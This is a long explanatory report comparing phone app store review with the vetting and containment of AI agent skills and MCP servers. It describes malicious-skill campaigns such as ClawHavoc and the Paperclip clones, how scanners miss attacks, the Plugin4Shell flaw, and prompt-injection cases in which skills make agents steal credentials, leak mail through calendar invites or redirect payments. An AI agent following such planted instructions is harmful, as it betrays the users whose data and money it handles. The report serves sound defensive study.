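Google's developer verification is even lighter because it checks only the developer's identity. The worldwide rollout will start in January 2027 with seven distributors, including Google Play and Samsung's store, and reach every other source over several months. Developers have already registered apps that account for more than 99% of Android installs, according to Pogorelec.

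Identity checks don't keep malware out on their own. Google was already verifying developers on Google Play when Zscaler found 77 malicious apps there.

The rule for unregistered apps may do more against fraud. Simons (2026), in *Android’s controversial sideloading rules go global in January*, explains that installing one takes several steps, including a 24-hour wait. Google designed the process partly to resist scams in which scammers pressure victims into installing an app. The wait gives victims time to think or ask a relative without anyone having to inspect the app, but it does nothing against a scammer who has registered.

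### Objections about control and cost

Critics of both companies accept that some checks are useful but object that the company that does the checking also controls access to customers and, in Apple's case, takes a share of sales. Epic called Apple's justifications a pretext. Gonzalez Rogers agreed only in part, finding that Apple's intellectual property argument didn't explain its 30% commission but accepting security and privacy as valid reasons, as witnesses on both sides had.

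The UK tribunal calculated damages as if Apple had charged 17.5% for distribution and 10% for payments. It acknowledged, according to PYMNTS, that these figures involved "informed guesswork". Apple strongly contests them.

Apple's main practical reply was that thorough review might not scale if developers could distribute apps anywhere and expected quick decisions. The judge was unconvinced, because Apple already reviews every app in its store and could hire more reviewers. She was less sure whether several stores would review better than one. Mickens thought more stores would mean more people looking for malware, while Rubin thought each store's reviewers would learn less from what they saw. The judge found both effects plausible and had no evidence on which was larger.

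Review also hurts developers by delaying apps and rejecting some by mistake. But small developers benefit when people feel safe installing apps from companies they have never heard of. A large company with a famous product depends less on that trust, which may be one reason Epic was so keen to leave.

On Android, the sharpest objections come from open-source stores. Gadget Hacks, a technology site, says these stores face the biggest structural problem. F-Droid, the best known, builds many apps from code that volunteers publish. It can't make those volunteers register with Google, and registering the apps in its own name would mean claiming control of other people's work. Critics also dislike having to identify themselves to one store's owner before they can distribute through another.

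Google replies that registration takes less than ten minutes, and points to its exemptions for hobbyists and experienced users. It has also published a guide for apps on open-source registries. These measures reduce the burden but do less to address the objection about control. A 24-hour wait will probably deter most people from installing an unregistered app, so a developer whom Google refuses to verify would lose most of their audience.

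### The harms that review can remove

Review adds the most protection when an app does harm using access the user willingly gave it. A sandbox can't stop an app from posing as a bank, but a reviewer who recognises the bank's logo can reject the app. The same is true of pirated apps, false descriptions and games that encourage children to give out their address. Some of the harm happens away from the phone, such as when someone relies on a safety app that keeps crashing.

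A reviewer can also question a tool's request for access before any user sees it, and one refusal protects everyone who might have approved the request without reading it.

Reviewers could in principle also catch some technical abuses, such as the code Reardon and colleagues found collecting phone identifiers through files that Android had left unprotected. A store that searched its apps for this code could have protected even phones that never got Google's fix.

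All of these harms leave some sign in the app or its listing at the time of review. But if Ana has a good reason to share her contacts with the notes app, neither a reviewer nor the sandbox can control what the company does with them once they reach its server.

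## How are agent tools vetted, and what has got through?

Reviewers of agent tools have to check written instructions as well as code. If the notes company publishes an agent skill, the main file may be a page of ordinary English that tells the agent how to save a note, and a malicious skill can look much the same. In *Do Not Mention This to the User*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) labelled 632 security problems in malicious skills and found 84% of them in the written instructions and only 8.5% in program code. A scanner that reads only code would therefore miss most of them.

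### Who may list a tool, and what the marketplace checks

ClawHub is the marketplace for OpenClaw, an open-source AI agent that became very popular in early 2026. According to OpenClaw's *Moderation and Account Safety*, publishing on ClawHub is open, and the main requirement is a GitHub account at least a week old. Koc, Rivera and colleagues (2026) report in *ClawHub Security Signals* that, before a skill appears in the catalogue, three scanners examine its files. A language model then reads their results, along with information about the skill's origin, and classifies the skill as clean, suspicious or malicious.

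Each audit covers a single release, so an update gets its own audit. According to OpenClaw's *Security Audits*, users can see the result, a risk level and any findings before they install, but an audit doesn't guarantee safety. Signed-in users can report a listing, and OpenClaw can hide it or ban the publisher. OpenClaw says a publisher who thinks a flag is wrong can appeal or ask for a rescan.

As of January 2026, the directories skills.rest and skillsmp.com built their listings by collecting skills from public GitHub repositories, so authors didn't have to submit them. Liu and colleagues found that neither directory vetted the skills.

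When the official MCP registry opened as a preview in September 2025, it checked publishers' identity and little else. It held descriptions of MCP servers and directions for getting them, but not their code. A publisher had to prove control of the GitHub account or web domain in the server's name. The registry left malware scanning to package registries such as npm and to other directories that reuse its listings.

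The OpenAI and Anthropic directories are closer to an app store. When OpenAI began accepting outside apps for ChatGPT in December 2025, it reviewed them before listing and required developers to resubmit an approved app if they wanted to change its tools. Anthropic also reviewed the MCP servers in its directory against a published policy, but it warned users of its separate plugin directory that it could not verify that plugins wouldn't change. Both companies may have changed their rules since. Resubmission can't catch every change, because many MCP servers run on the developer's own computers, where the developer can change what a tool does without changing the name and description the reviewer saw.

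The coding tool Cursor makes a stronger promise about plugin updates. The company says it reviews each one by hand before publishing it, according to *Plugin updates, local overrides, and cursor.directory trust boundary. Documentation gaps*, a post on Cursor's user forum. The poster couldn't tell from the documentation whether Cursor then installs the new version automatically, or whether a user can stay on an old one.

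### The ClawHub campaign of early 2026

Attackers began publishing malicious skills on ClawHub almost as soon as people started using it. OpenSourceMalware counted 28 published between January 27 and 29, 2026, and another 386 between January 31 and February 2. The attackers disguised most of them as cryptocurrency trading tools and tried to persuade users to run commands that installed malware, which stole passwords and cryptocurrency wallet keys. All the skills used the same server.

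Koi Security disclosed the campaign, usually called ClawHavoc, on February 1, according to SkillSafe's *ClawHavoc*. Koi had audited 2,857 skills and found 341 malicious ones, and it raised its count to 824 as the marketplace grew. SkillSafe puts the final total at 1,184 or more, from twelve publisher accounts. It cites several organisations for the total, but the number of accounts is less well supported.

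If both figures are right, each account published about 100 malicious skills on average. SkillSafe adds that many of them had identical descriptions with only the name changed. A marketplace could have noticed that pattern without understanding what the skills did. SkillSafe also calls the accounts compromised. If they were taken over from other people, a minimum account age would have done little to stop the attackers.

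ClawHub responded in February by adding VirusTotal, a service that runs files through about 70 antivirus engines, and by blocking downloads of skills judged malicious. It also began rescanning listed skills every day, which helps because antivirus companies often learn to recognise malware only after somebody has reported it. According to Unit 42, ClawHub has since removed the skills from these early campaigns or marked them as malicious.

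### Five skills that were still available

Unit 42 then looked for malicious skills that the new checks had missed. Between February and May 2026, it found five that users could still download.

Two of them, published on May 17, posed as assistants for users of the TradingView charting service and installed password-stealing malware on Macs. Although they used the same kind of lure as more than 300 skills in the first campaign, ClawHub's audit passed one and gave no verdict on the other.

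A third skill exploited a limit on what scanners will process, and VirusTotal marked it as clean. The security company JFrog had publicly described the skill in March, but it was still available in mid-May, so this was partly a failure to follow up on reports.

The last two skills contained no conventional malware. One offered advice on banks and brokerages, but it told the agent to fetch a product list from the publisher's server and always use the referral links in it, so the publisher could change the recommendations without updating the skill. The other had agents pay cryptocurrency into a shared pool to launch a new token, which the operator bought first at the lowest price. An antivirus engine has little to detect in either case, because the harm comes from instructions that serve someone other than the user.

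OpenClaw deleted all five skills and banned the accounts after Unit 42 reported them. On June 1, ClawHub announced that NVIDIA would also help screen skills. Unit 42's parent company sells protection against such threats. The five skills are only the ones its researchers found, so they can't be used to calculate what share of malicious skills get past screening.

### From 98,380 skills to 157

In the most careful attempt to count malicious skills, Liu and colleagues collected 98,380 skills from skills.rest and skillsmp.com in January 2026. They narrowed these down in stages, running the suspicious ones to see what they did.

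| Stage | Skills remaining |
|---|---|
| Collected from the two directories | 98,380 |
| Matched a suspicious pattern in code or instructions | 4,287 |
| Did something suspicious when run | 762 |
| Confirmed malicious by two reviewers | 157 |

In the first stage, software searched scripts for patterns such as code that reads passwords, and a language model searched the written instructions for attempts to override the user. The researchers then ran each of the 4,287 candidates in an isolated environment stocked with fake passwords and keys, and recorded the candidate's network connections, file access and system calls. Two researchers separately examined the 762 skills that triggered an alert, and confirmed a skill as malicious only if both thought this at least probable.

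Most of the other 605 were legitimate tools with alarming functions, such as password managers and security-testing programs. A marketplace that had blocked all 4,287 candidates would have blocked about 26 unconfirmed skills for every confirmed one.

The 157 confirmed malicious skills are a minimum, partly because each run lasted at most 60 seconds, so a skill that waited longer would have looked harmless. When the researchers reviewed 413 of the 4,130 unconfirmed candidates by hand, they classed 1.9% as missed attacks. At that rate, the 4,130 would include about 78 missed attacks, bringing the total to around 235. Another 93% of the sample had dormant triggers that the test hadn't activated, and some of those skills may have been malicious. The researchers never ran the 94,093 skills that matched no pattern.

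One actor was responsible for 54% of the 157 confirmed malicious skills, mostly templated imitations of known brands. The directories removed all 157 after Liu and colleagues reported them.

### Why the estimates differ so much

Liu and colleagues' 157 skills are 0.16% of those they collected, but the highest rate in the table below is more than 200 times that. The security company Snyk (2026) reported a critical flaw in 13% of the skills it examined. Unit 42 cites a Bitdefender finding that about 17% of skills analysed in ClawHub's first weeks carried malicious payloads. Liu and colleagues cite two earlier scans, one by Cisco. The table also includes Koi's first audit, the ClawHub count from *From Instructions to Exploits*, and ClawHub's own end-of-May verdicts on 67,453 skills, published by Koc and colleagues.

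| Who counted | What they counted | Share of skills |
|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues | Malicious behaviour confirmed after a test run | 0.16% |
| ClawHub | Its own verdict of "malicious" | 0.3% |
| *From Instructions to Exploits* | Confirmed malicious skills on ClawHub | 0.95% |
| Cisco | Findings its scanner rated critical | 10.7% |
| Koi Security | Malicious skills in its first ClawHub audit | 11.9% |
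| Snyk | At least one critical flaw | 13% |
| Bitdefender | Malicious payloads in ClawHub's first weeks | about 17% |
| An earlier scan cited by Liu and colleagues | Potentially risky patterns | 26.1% |
| ClawHub | Its own verdict of "suspicious" | 37.8% |

Much of the difference comes from what each study counted. A legitimate skill with a careless flaw counts as a critical finding but not as malware. A risky pattern may be just a line that reads a password, which the notes skill might need to log in. Headlines can also blur these categories. Snyk's headline gives 36% as the share of skills with prompt injection, while Trent (2026), in *When Your AI Coding Agent Becomes the Attack Vector*, summarises the study as finding some security flaw in more than a third.

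Koi and Bitdefender found such high rates of malware itself because they examined ClawHub when it was small and under attack, so a few hundred uploads made up a large share of its listings. By late June it had 65,175 listings, and the same 341 skills would have been about 0.5% of the total. ClawHub's own figure covers only skills that were public at the end of May, so it excludes any that ClawHub had already removed.

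The results also depend on which marketplace is studied. Liu and colleagues studied directories that collect skills from GitHub, and finished gathering their data before the main wave of the ClawHub campaign, so their 0.16% and Bitdefender's 17% could both be accurate.

### Scanners that look for different things

ClawHub's three scanners rarely flag the same skill. Koc and colleagues, who work for the OpenClaw Foundation and NVIDIA, found that 82% of the flagged skills were flagged by only one scanner. All three flagged 468 of the 67,453 skills.

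The scanners examine different parts of a skill:

- VirusTotal checks files against known malware and checks the reputation of web addresses.
- Static analysis searches code and text for risky patterns, such as exposed passwords or commands that download and run a program.
- SkillSpector, made by NVIDIA, uses fixed rules and a language model to assess what the instructions would have an agent do, and how much access that would take.

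Only about 10% of the skills included any code files, so VirusTotal often had little to analyze. SkillSpector, by contrast, might flag a legitimate notes skill because it sends private text to an outside server. Koc and colleagues say SkillSpector's findings often mean that a skill could do a lot of damage, not that its author intends harm.

The pattern of flags fits this explanation. VirusTotal flagged 150 of the 206 skills that ClawHub judged malicious, while SkillSpector flagged only 14. SkillSpector flagged 75% of the 25,504 skills judged suspicious. The model that gave the verdicts received the scanners' results as input, so these figures aren't independent evidence of accuracy.

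Little overlap between the scanners' flags could mean that each scanner catches real problems the others miss, or that many of the flags are wrong. To find out, somebody has to check the skills without relying on the scanners.

### Checking the scanners against people

*After the Party* (Xiong and Zhang, 2026) compares skill scans from VirusTotal, static analysis and a language model scanner. In June 2026, 61,990 skills had a conclusive result from all three. At least one scanner flagged 24,148 of these skills and all three flagged 446, so the scanners disagreed on 23,702.

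To judge which scanners were right, the researchers needed skills whose exact files they could still examine. Only 276 qualified, because a skill's current version had to match a copy archived in March. Two people with security experience labelled a sample of 180 without seeing the scanners' results, then settled their disagreements. They flagged a skill if it raised a definite concern that a person should review, such as a risk to privacy or money, even if malice wasn't proven. In the final labels, 69 skills were flagged and 111 were not.

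The results below are weighted to represent all 276 skills.

| Scanner | Sensitivity | False-positive rate | Share of its flags that were right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language model | 61.06% | 18.72% | 67.40% |
| Static analysis | 21.67% | 4.62% | 74.84% |
| VirusTotal | 25.11% | 15.46% | 50.74% |

Using all three scanners instead of the language model alone helped little and appears to have mostly added false alarms. People found a concern in 24% of the skills that no scanner flagged. Together with the rates in the table, this implies that the three scanners combined caught about 65% of the concerns, compared with 61% for the language model alone. Their combined false-positive rate would be about 31%, up from 19%.

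VirusTotal looks for malware, and most of the concerns here probably weren't malware, so the test is a weak measure of how well VirusTotal detects it. The sample also leaves out every skill that was new or updated after March, and a recent attack would be in one of those. With only 180 labelled skills, the margins of error are wide, and the language model's sensitivity could plausibly be anywhere from 53% to 70%.

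The language model scanner's flags would also be correct much less often when searching for malicious skills. About 39% of the 276 skills raised a concern. If malicious skills made up 1% of a marketplace, and the scanner had the same sensitivity and false-positive rate for them, about 3% of its flags would be correct.

Users add little vetting of their own. Xiong and Zhang found that 78% of ClawHub's listings had neither a star nor a comment. Of the skills they could read, 85% mentioned at least one sensitive capability, such as running commands or using the network. Downloads were concentrated, with the top 10% of skills (about 6,500) receiving 47% of the total and the top 1% receiving 21%.

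### A harmless test that passed

All of these scanners examine a skill at one moment, but an agent may follow it weeks later. In June 2026 the security company AIR tested this check-to-use gap with its own skill. *A fake AI agent skill passed every security scanner* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the skill contained nothing malicious but sent agents to a web page that AIR could rewrite after the scan. Every scanner AIR tried, including ones from Cisco and NVIDIA, marked the skill safe.

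AIR put the skill in a popular marketplace, promoted it with an Instagram ad, and says the skill reached about 26,000 agents, some on corporate accounts. The test collected only users' email addresses. AIR later said it had "seized control" of the agents, which describes what it could have done.

The skill was harmless when the scanners checked it, so they weren't exactly wrong. They could have flagged the link, but flagging every link to outside documentation would cause many false alarms because so many legitimate skills have them. The notes skill, for example, might well link to the company's own help pages.

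AIR's *Plugin4Shell* also describes earlier research into 925 skills already in use whose source repositories someone other than the maintainer could take over. AIR puts the number of affected agents at 134,000. Both counts are AIR's own, and it benefits if they look alarming because it sells a vetted marketplace and a filter for agent tools.

### Clones that turned malicious

Criminals exploited the same gap a few weeks later on skills.sh, a skill directory run by the cloud company Vercel. Zenity Labs' *Attackers Target Agents via The Skill Supply Chain* describes how somebody copied the skills of Paperclip, a popular AI tool, and published them under an almost identical name.

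| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| July 5 | The copied skills appear on skills.sh, still harmless |
| July 11 | The attacker adds malicious instructions, and the skills reach eighth place on the trending list |
| July 13 | The attacker publishes a malicious package on PyPI, which researchers detect in under two hours |
| July 20 | A second PyPI package appears, and researchers detect it within an hour |
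| August 1 | Zenity notices the skills |
| August 2 | Vercel and GitHub remove them within 12 hours of Zenity's report |

The malicious instructions had agents download a program that searched for passwords and keys to cloud services, code repositories and databases. The instructions were in a setup guide, separate from the skills' main files, that an agent would open only when it needed to install Paperclip.

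The same attacker's packages lasted an hour or two on PyPI, but the skills lasted 22 days on skills.sh. Several companies scan new PyPI releases and compete to report malware. Zenity came across the attacker's skills while testing a large batch of skills for a conference talk, which suggests that nobody was watching skills.sh as closely.

Nobody knows how many people lost passwords. The skills had more than 1.7 million installs in total by August 2, but Zenity Labs stresses that this isn't a count of people. The total covers several related skills, some with nearly 300,000 installs each, and one person may have installed them all. Some installs also came before July 11, while the skills were still harmless.

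Zenity found dozens of other skills with malicious or dangerous behaviour, according to TechRadar's *Experts warn malicious AI skills are hitting more victims than ever*. Removing skills from the directory didn't disable installed copies, so users had to delete those themselves.

### Plugin4Shell

Marketplaces can reduce the risk of a tool changing after review by approving one exact version of it. Many plugin marketplaces for coding agents do this by recording a commit hash, a string of characters that identifies one snapshot of the code. The agent is supposed to install that snapshot, even if the author has since published a newer version.

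On September 17, 2026, AIR disclosed that four leading coding agents, Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex, GitHub Copilot and Google's Gemini CLI, requested the approved snapshot of a plugin but never checked that they had received it. Someone who controlled the plugin's repository could therefore make an agent install different code while the agent reported no problem. AIR named the flaw Plugin4Shell.

Trent explains that Claude Code and Codex update plugins automatically by default, so an attacker could replace a harmless plugin installed long before, without any action by the victim. The error was in the agent, so the attack could work even if the marketplace's reviewers did their job perfectly. AIR says that a marketplace can't fully fix the problem for the same reason.

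To fix the flaw, the agent only needs to compare the downloaded plugin's hash with the approved one and stop if they differ. According to *Plugin4Shell* (Constantin, 2026), AIR reported the flaw in June, and the companies responded differently.

| Agent | Status on September 21, 2026 |
|---|---|
| Claude Code | Fixed in version 2.1.179 |
| Codex | Fixed in version 0.146.0 |
| GitHub Copilot | No fix released |
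| Gemini CLI | No fix planned, because Google is retiring it |

Trent, writing on October 26, mentioned no later fix for Copilot. The "millions" of affected agents in AIR's headline is an estimate of how many had the flaw, not how many were attacked. AIR built working demonstrations of the attack in May.

Even a correct check covers only the files in the approved snapshot. AIR's test skill would have passed such a check because its files never changed, and only the web page they pointed to could change.

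## What limits an agent tool once it is running?

How tightly a platform can contain an agent tool depends first on whether the tool is a program. A phone app runs as its own process, which the operating system can sandbox. A skill is mostly text that the agent reads and then acts on with the agent's own access, so there is no separate process to confine.

### A skill acts through the agent

Suppose Ana installs a calendar skill that finds meeting proposals in her email and sends out invitations. Installing it just copies a folder to where her agent looks for skills. According to Agent Skills' *Specification*, which defines the format, the agent loads only the skill's name and description when it starts. When a task seems to call for the skill, the agent loads the whole instruction file and can then open other files in the folder or run its scripts.

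From that point the skill can use everything the session has, including Ana's files, her network connection and any accounts she is logged in to. Pandey, Singh and colleagues (2026) point out in *Beyond Maliciousness* that installation adds no new privilege. Ana's agent could already read her mail, but now a stranger can direct the agent. The skill uses the agent's existing permissions, known as its ambient authority, and a malicious skill turns the agent into a confused deputy, a program that misuses its permissions on someone else's behalf.

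Sharing one process also makes it hard to tell tools apart. Android's kernel can identify which app is requesting the contacts from its user ID. If Ana's agent has loaded three skills and opens a file, the operating system can trace the access only to the agent.

### Local and remote MCP servers

An MCP server is a program, and how much Ana can constrain it depends on where it runs. A local server runs on her computer, usually as a process that the agent starts. By default it gets the same access as the agent, but the operating system can isolate it. A remote server runs on its publisher's computers. Ana can limit what her agent sends to it, but nothing on her machine can control what the server does with the data.

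MCP also lacks a central permission system like Android's, so each server's programmers decide what to check. *Give Them an Inch and They Will Take a Mile* (2026) found that some servers check nothing and many ask for authorization once and save the result. The saved approval covers the server and the resource, no matter who makes the next request. If Ana lets a mail server open her inbox for one task, a malicious skill could later get the agent to use the same approval.

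*AgentBound* (Bühler, Biagiola and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that isolates each local server in a container, a kind of sandbox. A manifest lists the general capabilities the server needs, such as reading files or using the network. The user fills in the details, such as which folder or web address the server may access, and the container blocks everything else. This adds less than a millisecond to each operation.

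In tests on malicious servers, AgentBound blocked nine attacks and missed five. It stopped a maps server that secretly switched to a different network address, because that address wasn't on the list of allowed addresses. It missed an attack by a server that tells the time. The server's description included an instruction to redirect any cryptocurrency transfer the agent made with a different tool. The time server never tried to leave its container, which restricted its code but not the effect of its text on an agent that could move money.

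Bühler and colleagues asked the maintainers of 96 popular servers to check manifests that a language model had written from the servers' code. Seventeen accepted the manifest, four rejected it, and most never answered. The researchers didn't measure whether agents could still complete their tasks.

### What 6,309 skills could reach

Pandey and colleagues measured how much of an agent's access each skill uses, separately from whether the skill seems malicious. They scanned 6,309 listings from ClawHub and skillsmp in July and August 2026. A language model read every file in each skill. An agent then ran all but three of the skills in a sandbox, and for most of them a second model judged the record of the run.

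Half of the skills showed evidence that they could run shell commands, which can do almost anything the user's account permits. About 35% could read files, 31% could write them, 31% could send data over the network, and 13% could access passwords or keys. Seven in ten had at least one of these or a similarly powerful capability.

Only 338 skills, or 5.4%, got a verdict of suspicious or malicious. That share is well above ClawHub's own 0.3%, partly because ClawHub's figure covers only malicious skills. About a third of the skills with any sign of a threat were offensive security tools, which have legitimate uses.

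Each skill also received an exposure score from 0 to 10, based on how far its capabilities reach and on factors such as how independently it acts.

| Exposure | Judged benign | Judged suspicious | Judged malicious | Share judged benign |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 3,658 | 0 | 0 | 100% |
| Medium | 1,007 | 23 | 0 | 98% |
| High | 745 | 75 | 52 | 85% |
| Critical | 561 | 34 | 154 | 75% |
| All skills | 5,971 | 132 | 206 | 95% |

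Of the 1,621 skills with high or critical exposure, 1,306 (about four in five) had a benign verdict. A marketplace that looks only for bad intent would approve all of these without checking whether they need so much access. But exposure would be a poor test of malice, because rejecting every skill with high or critical exposure would exclude about four benign skills for each suspicious one.

High exposure matters more because a benign skill may become harmful later. Of the 2,871 skills that relied on outside packages or other dependencies, 99% did not fix the version of at least one of them. If an update to that dependency is malicious, a skill with shell access could do serious damage even if its author changes nothing.

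Language models produced the verdicts, and Metano Labs, where most of the researchers work, built the scanner. When the researchers rescanned 89 skills, 84% got the same verdict. People had not finished reviewing the 338 flagged skills, so the share flagged correctly is unknown. The researchers did read 140 randomly chosen skills that had been rated benign, each in full, and found no missed threats. That result is statistically compatible with a miss rate of up to about 2.1%, or roughly 125 of the 5,971.

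Running each skill once also reveals little about what it can do. Half of the skills could use a shell, but only about one in twelve did so during the test. Some of that activity may have come from the test agent itself, since most skills had no comparison run without the skill. Reading the files and running the skill tended to flag different skills. Of the 336 that at least one method flagged as a threat, only 11 were flagged by both.

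The sample doesn't represent either marketplace. Pandey and colleagues deliberately left out the most popular skills and the unused ones, and one publisher supplied 266 of the listings. The percentages describe the middle of the market at best, although the gap between 5.4% and seven in ten is probably too wide to come from sampling alone.

### Why "allowed-tools" doesn't restrict a skill

Skill authors can fill in a field called "allowed-tools", which the specification marks as experimental and defines as a list of tools that are "pre-approved to run". In at least one major agent, listing a tool removes its permission prompt and leaves every other tool available as before, so the field loosens restrictions even though it looks like a permission manifest.

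If Ana's calendar skill lists the mail tool, her agent can read her mail without asking her. If it doesn't list the shell, the skill can still tell the agent to run a command, and Ana gets the usual prompt. Leaving a tool off the list therefore doesn't block it, whereas an Android app can't use a permission that it leaves out of its manifest.

Most authors don't use the field. Pandey and colleagues could read the header of 6,061 skills, and 770 of those, or 12.7%, declared any tools. They compared each declaration with what the skill's files could do:

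- 457 declarations (59%) left out something the skill could do.
- 304 (39%) included something it showed no sign of needing.
- 166 (22%) matched.

The figures add up to more than 100% because 157 declarations contained both errors. Understating is more common but less harmful to the user, since the prompts for the unlisted tools stay in place. It mainly misleads a reviewer who relies on the list. Overstating removes prompts for tools that the skill doesn't need.

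Studies of phone apps and browser extensions have generally found that developers request more access than they need. Pandey and colleagues attribute the difference between apps and skills to enforcement, because a phone app has to request access before using it and a skill doesn't. Even an honest author couldn't describe a skill completely, because the field has no term for reading passwords or environment variables, where programs often keep their keys.

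### The sandboxes in coding agents

Coding agents increasingly come with sandboxes, but these restrict the agent's commands in general rather than particular skills. The table gives the defaults for two of them, based on Anthropic's documentation as of October 2026 and OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* as of June.

| | Claude Code | Codex, on the user's computer |
|---|---|---|
| Is the sandbox on by default? | No | Yes |
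| Where commands can write | The working folder and a temporary folder | The working folder and temporary folders |
| Network access for commands | No sites until the user or a classifier approves them | Off |
| MCP tools | Local servers run outside the sandbox | Calls need approval if the tool labels them destructive |

Claude Code's sandbox covers only shell commands and the programs they start. A script in Ana's calendar skill would run inside it. But if the skill's instructions have the agent open a file with its built-in reading tool, the sandbox doesn't apply, and Claude Code's permission rules control access instead.

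By default, sandboxed commands can still read nearly every file on the computer, including those that hold passwords and keys. Users have to list the credentials they want to protect. They can block a credential completely or, in some cases, have Claude Code give the command a placeholder and substitute the real value only in requests to approved sites. A skill that copied the placeholder would not get the real credential. Codex users can also make chosen files unreadable, according to OpenAI.

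Some defaults favour convenience over containment. If Claude Code's sandbox can't start, for example because a component is missing, commands run without it. If a command fails inside the sandbox, the agent may try it again outside, usually after the user or the approval classifier allows it. Users can turn off both behaviours, and employers can turn them off for all their staff.

Other defaults are strict. Sandboxed commands in Claude Code can't change the folders where it keeps skills and settings, even when those folders are inside the working folder, so a malicious script can't use a command to install a second skill or give itself more permissions. Codex protects similar folders. Its cloud version makes stored secrets available while it prepares the environment, then removes them before the agent starts work.

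Codex always requires approval for a destructive MCP tool call if the tool is labeled as destructive. The tool's publisher writes that label, so the rule depends on the publisher's honesty.

OpenAI sets stricter limits for its own staff. According to *Running Codex safely*, the company requires the sandbox and lets Codex contact only expected destinations without approval. A list like this works best if the destinations are narrow. Anthropic warns that allowing a site as broad as GitHub can let data leak, because anyone can store files there. Anthropic's sandbox checks the name of the site a command connects to but doesn't normally decrypt the traffic.

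### How a calendar skill can leak mail

Ana asks her agent to set up the budget meeting that Ben suggested by email. The agent follows the calendar skill, finds Ben's message, creates an event and invites him. A malicious version of the skill also has the agent copy a confidential email into the event's description and add a stranger to the guest list. The calendar service then sends the stranger the email in an ordinary invitation.

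A file sandbox has nothing to block here, because the mail comes from an online service and the agent never opens a protected file. A network sandbox can detect the connection to the calendar service, but Ana has to allow it for the skill to work. Decrypting the traffic wouldn't help unless somebody could also tell which text belonged in the invitation.

The agent can make this mistake without a malicious skill. A stranger could send Ana an email containing a prompt injection, and a legitimate calendar skill would pass it to the agent. Security researchers call the combination of private data, untrusted content and a way to send data out the "lethal trifecta". Pandey and colleagues found it in 628 of their listings, or about one in ten, though they didn't observe any of those skills leaking data. They suggest that marketplaces review these skills by hand.

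Schneider's one-bit monitor could stop the leak with a rule against sending anything after reading mail. That rule would also stop the skill from doing its job, which is to read mail and then send invitations. A useful rule has to depend on who gets an invitation or what it contains.

### Permissions for each skill

Giving each skill its own permissions is the closest equivalent to a phone's permission system. *SkillGuard* (Pan, Sun and colleagues, 2026) does this for Codex, Claude Code and Google's Gemini CLI. Each skill comes with a manifest listing what it may do. Before the agent calls a tool, SkillGuard works out which permission the call needs, such as reading files or posting to the web, and checks it against the manifest. For shell commands, a small read-only agent determines the permissions needed by examining the command and any scripts it uses.

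Pan and colleagues tested SkillGuard on 50 skills with malicious instructions added. The disguised version made the instruction look like a normal step in the work, such as making a backup, while the obvious version inserted it without disguise. Attack counts below are out of 50 runs, and completed-task counts are out of 41 or 42. The first number is without SkillGuard and the second is with it.

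| Agent | Disguised attacks that succeeded | Obvious attacks that succeeded | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini CLI | 39 → 27 | 28 → 18 | 39 → 39 |
| Codex | 12 → 3 | 24 → 7 | 40 → 32 |
| Claude Code | 2 → 1 | 3 → 2 | 29 → 29 |

Across the three agents, the success rate fell from 35.3% to 20.7% for disguised attacks and from 36.7% to 18.0% for obvious ones. The share of tasks completed fell from 87.1% to 80.6%, entirely because of Codex. Pan and colleagues suggest that SkillGuard sometimes blocked legitimate steps that the manifest had left out. They counted completed tasks only in the runs with disguised attacks, so the effect on ordinary work could differ. All three agents used small models, and stronger ones may resist more attacks on their own.

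SkillGuard increased token use by about 25% on average, and its effect on speed varied by agent. Codex took almost twice as long because it tended to make a new plan after each refusal, while Claude Code finished 43% sooner because it tended to stop.

Pan and colleagues consider their security results a lower bound, because the test automatically approved every request that the manifest covered, and a real user might refuse some. However, SkillGuard would probably do worse against a malicious author, because the researchers wrote the manifests themselves from the clean version of each skill. This is a fair way to model someone tampering with an honest skill, but the author of a malicious skill would also write its manifest and could declare everything the theft required.

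One of the attacks that SkillGuard missed closely resembles the calendar leak. A skill for sending email included an instruction to forward the whole inbox to an outside address "for monitoring". Forwarding needs the same permissions as sending, which the manifest already included. Pan and colleagues propose limiting each skill to particular web addresses. That would stop a skill from uploading files to an unknown server, but it wouldn't stop this attack if the forwarded mail went through the same email service as other messages.

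### Limits for each task

A narrower limit would allow only what Ana has asked for. *SkillScope* (2026) proposes checking whether each sensitive action is within the scope of the user's current task and necessary to complete it. Setting up a meeting with Ben requires reading his message and inviting him, but not inviting a stranger, so the agent couldn't send the leaking invitation.

The limit works only if the request is interpreted correctly. If Ana asks for a meeting with "everyone who needs to be there", something has to decide who that includes. *From Tool Connection to Execution Control* (2026) found that strict approvals for individual calls can block legitimate variations in how an agent does a job. They also can't detect sensitive text sent as an ordinary part of a call to an approved destination. If the skill put the confidential email in Ben's invitation, a limit on guests would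 allow it, because Ben is supposed to be invited.

### Tracking where data came from

Information-flow control deals with this by keeping track of where each piece of data came from and who may see it. CaMeL, the system that later research most often tests, combines such tracking with a strict division of work between two language models. With Ana's request, it would work roughly like this:

1. A planning model reads the request but none of her mail. It writes a short program that finds Ben's message, extracts the date and time, and invites him.
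2. The program fetches the message. A second, quarantined model reads it and returns the date and time. It can't change the program.
3. CaMeL labels each value with its source and with the people allowed to see it, and the labels follow the data through every later step.
4. Before the program sends the invitation, a policy checks that each guest may see everything in it.

If Ben's message contains a prompt injection meant to add another guest, the program stays the same because the planning model never received the message. The labels protect against a different mistake, in which a confidential email ends up in the invitation. The policy blocks the call because the email's label doesn't include Ben.

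The division between the models is much less useful against a malicious skill. The planning model presumably has to read the skill's instructions to follow them, so the skill could influence the program from the start. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) describes a similar weakness when several CaMeL agents work together. One agent passed on a message containing an injection, and the next agent's planning model read it as an instruction and sent private data to the attacker.

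*The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) reran CaMeL and found a case even closer to a skill, in which the task was to read a file and follow its instructions precisely. The planning model wrote a program that could carry out whatever the file called for, so an attacker who controlled the file could still direct the agent. The policy checks were turned off in this case. For a skill like Ana's, the policies would therefore have to provide most of the protection.

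Those policies can make an agent less useful. In the same reruns, CaMeL blocked every attack when the checks were on, but with what the paper calls a "utility collapse". With the checks off, 138 of 141 attacks in one category succeeded against one of the models. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* describes CaMeL's loss of utility as comparatively modest and likely to shrink as models get better at planning and writing code. Much of the disagreement may be due to differences in how strict the policies are and which model does the planning.

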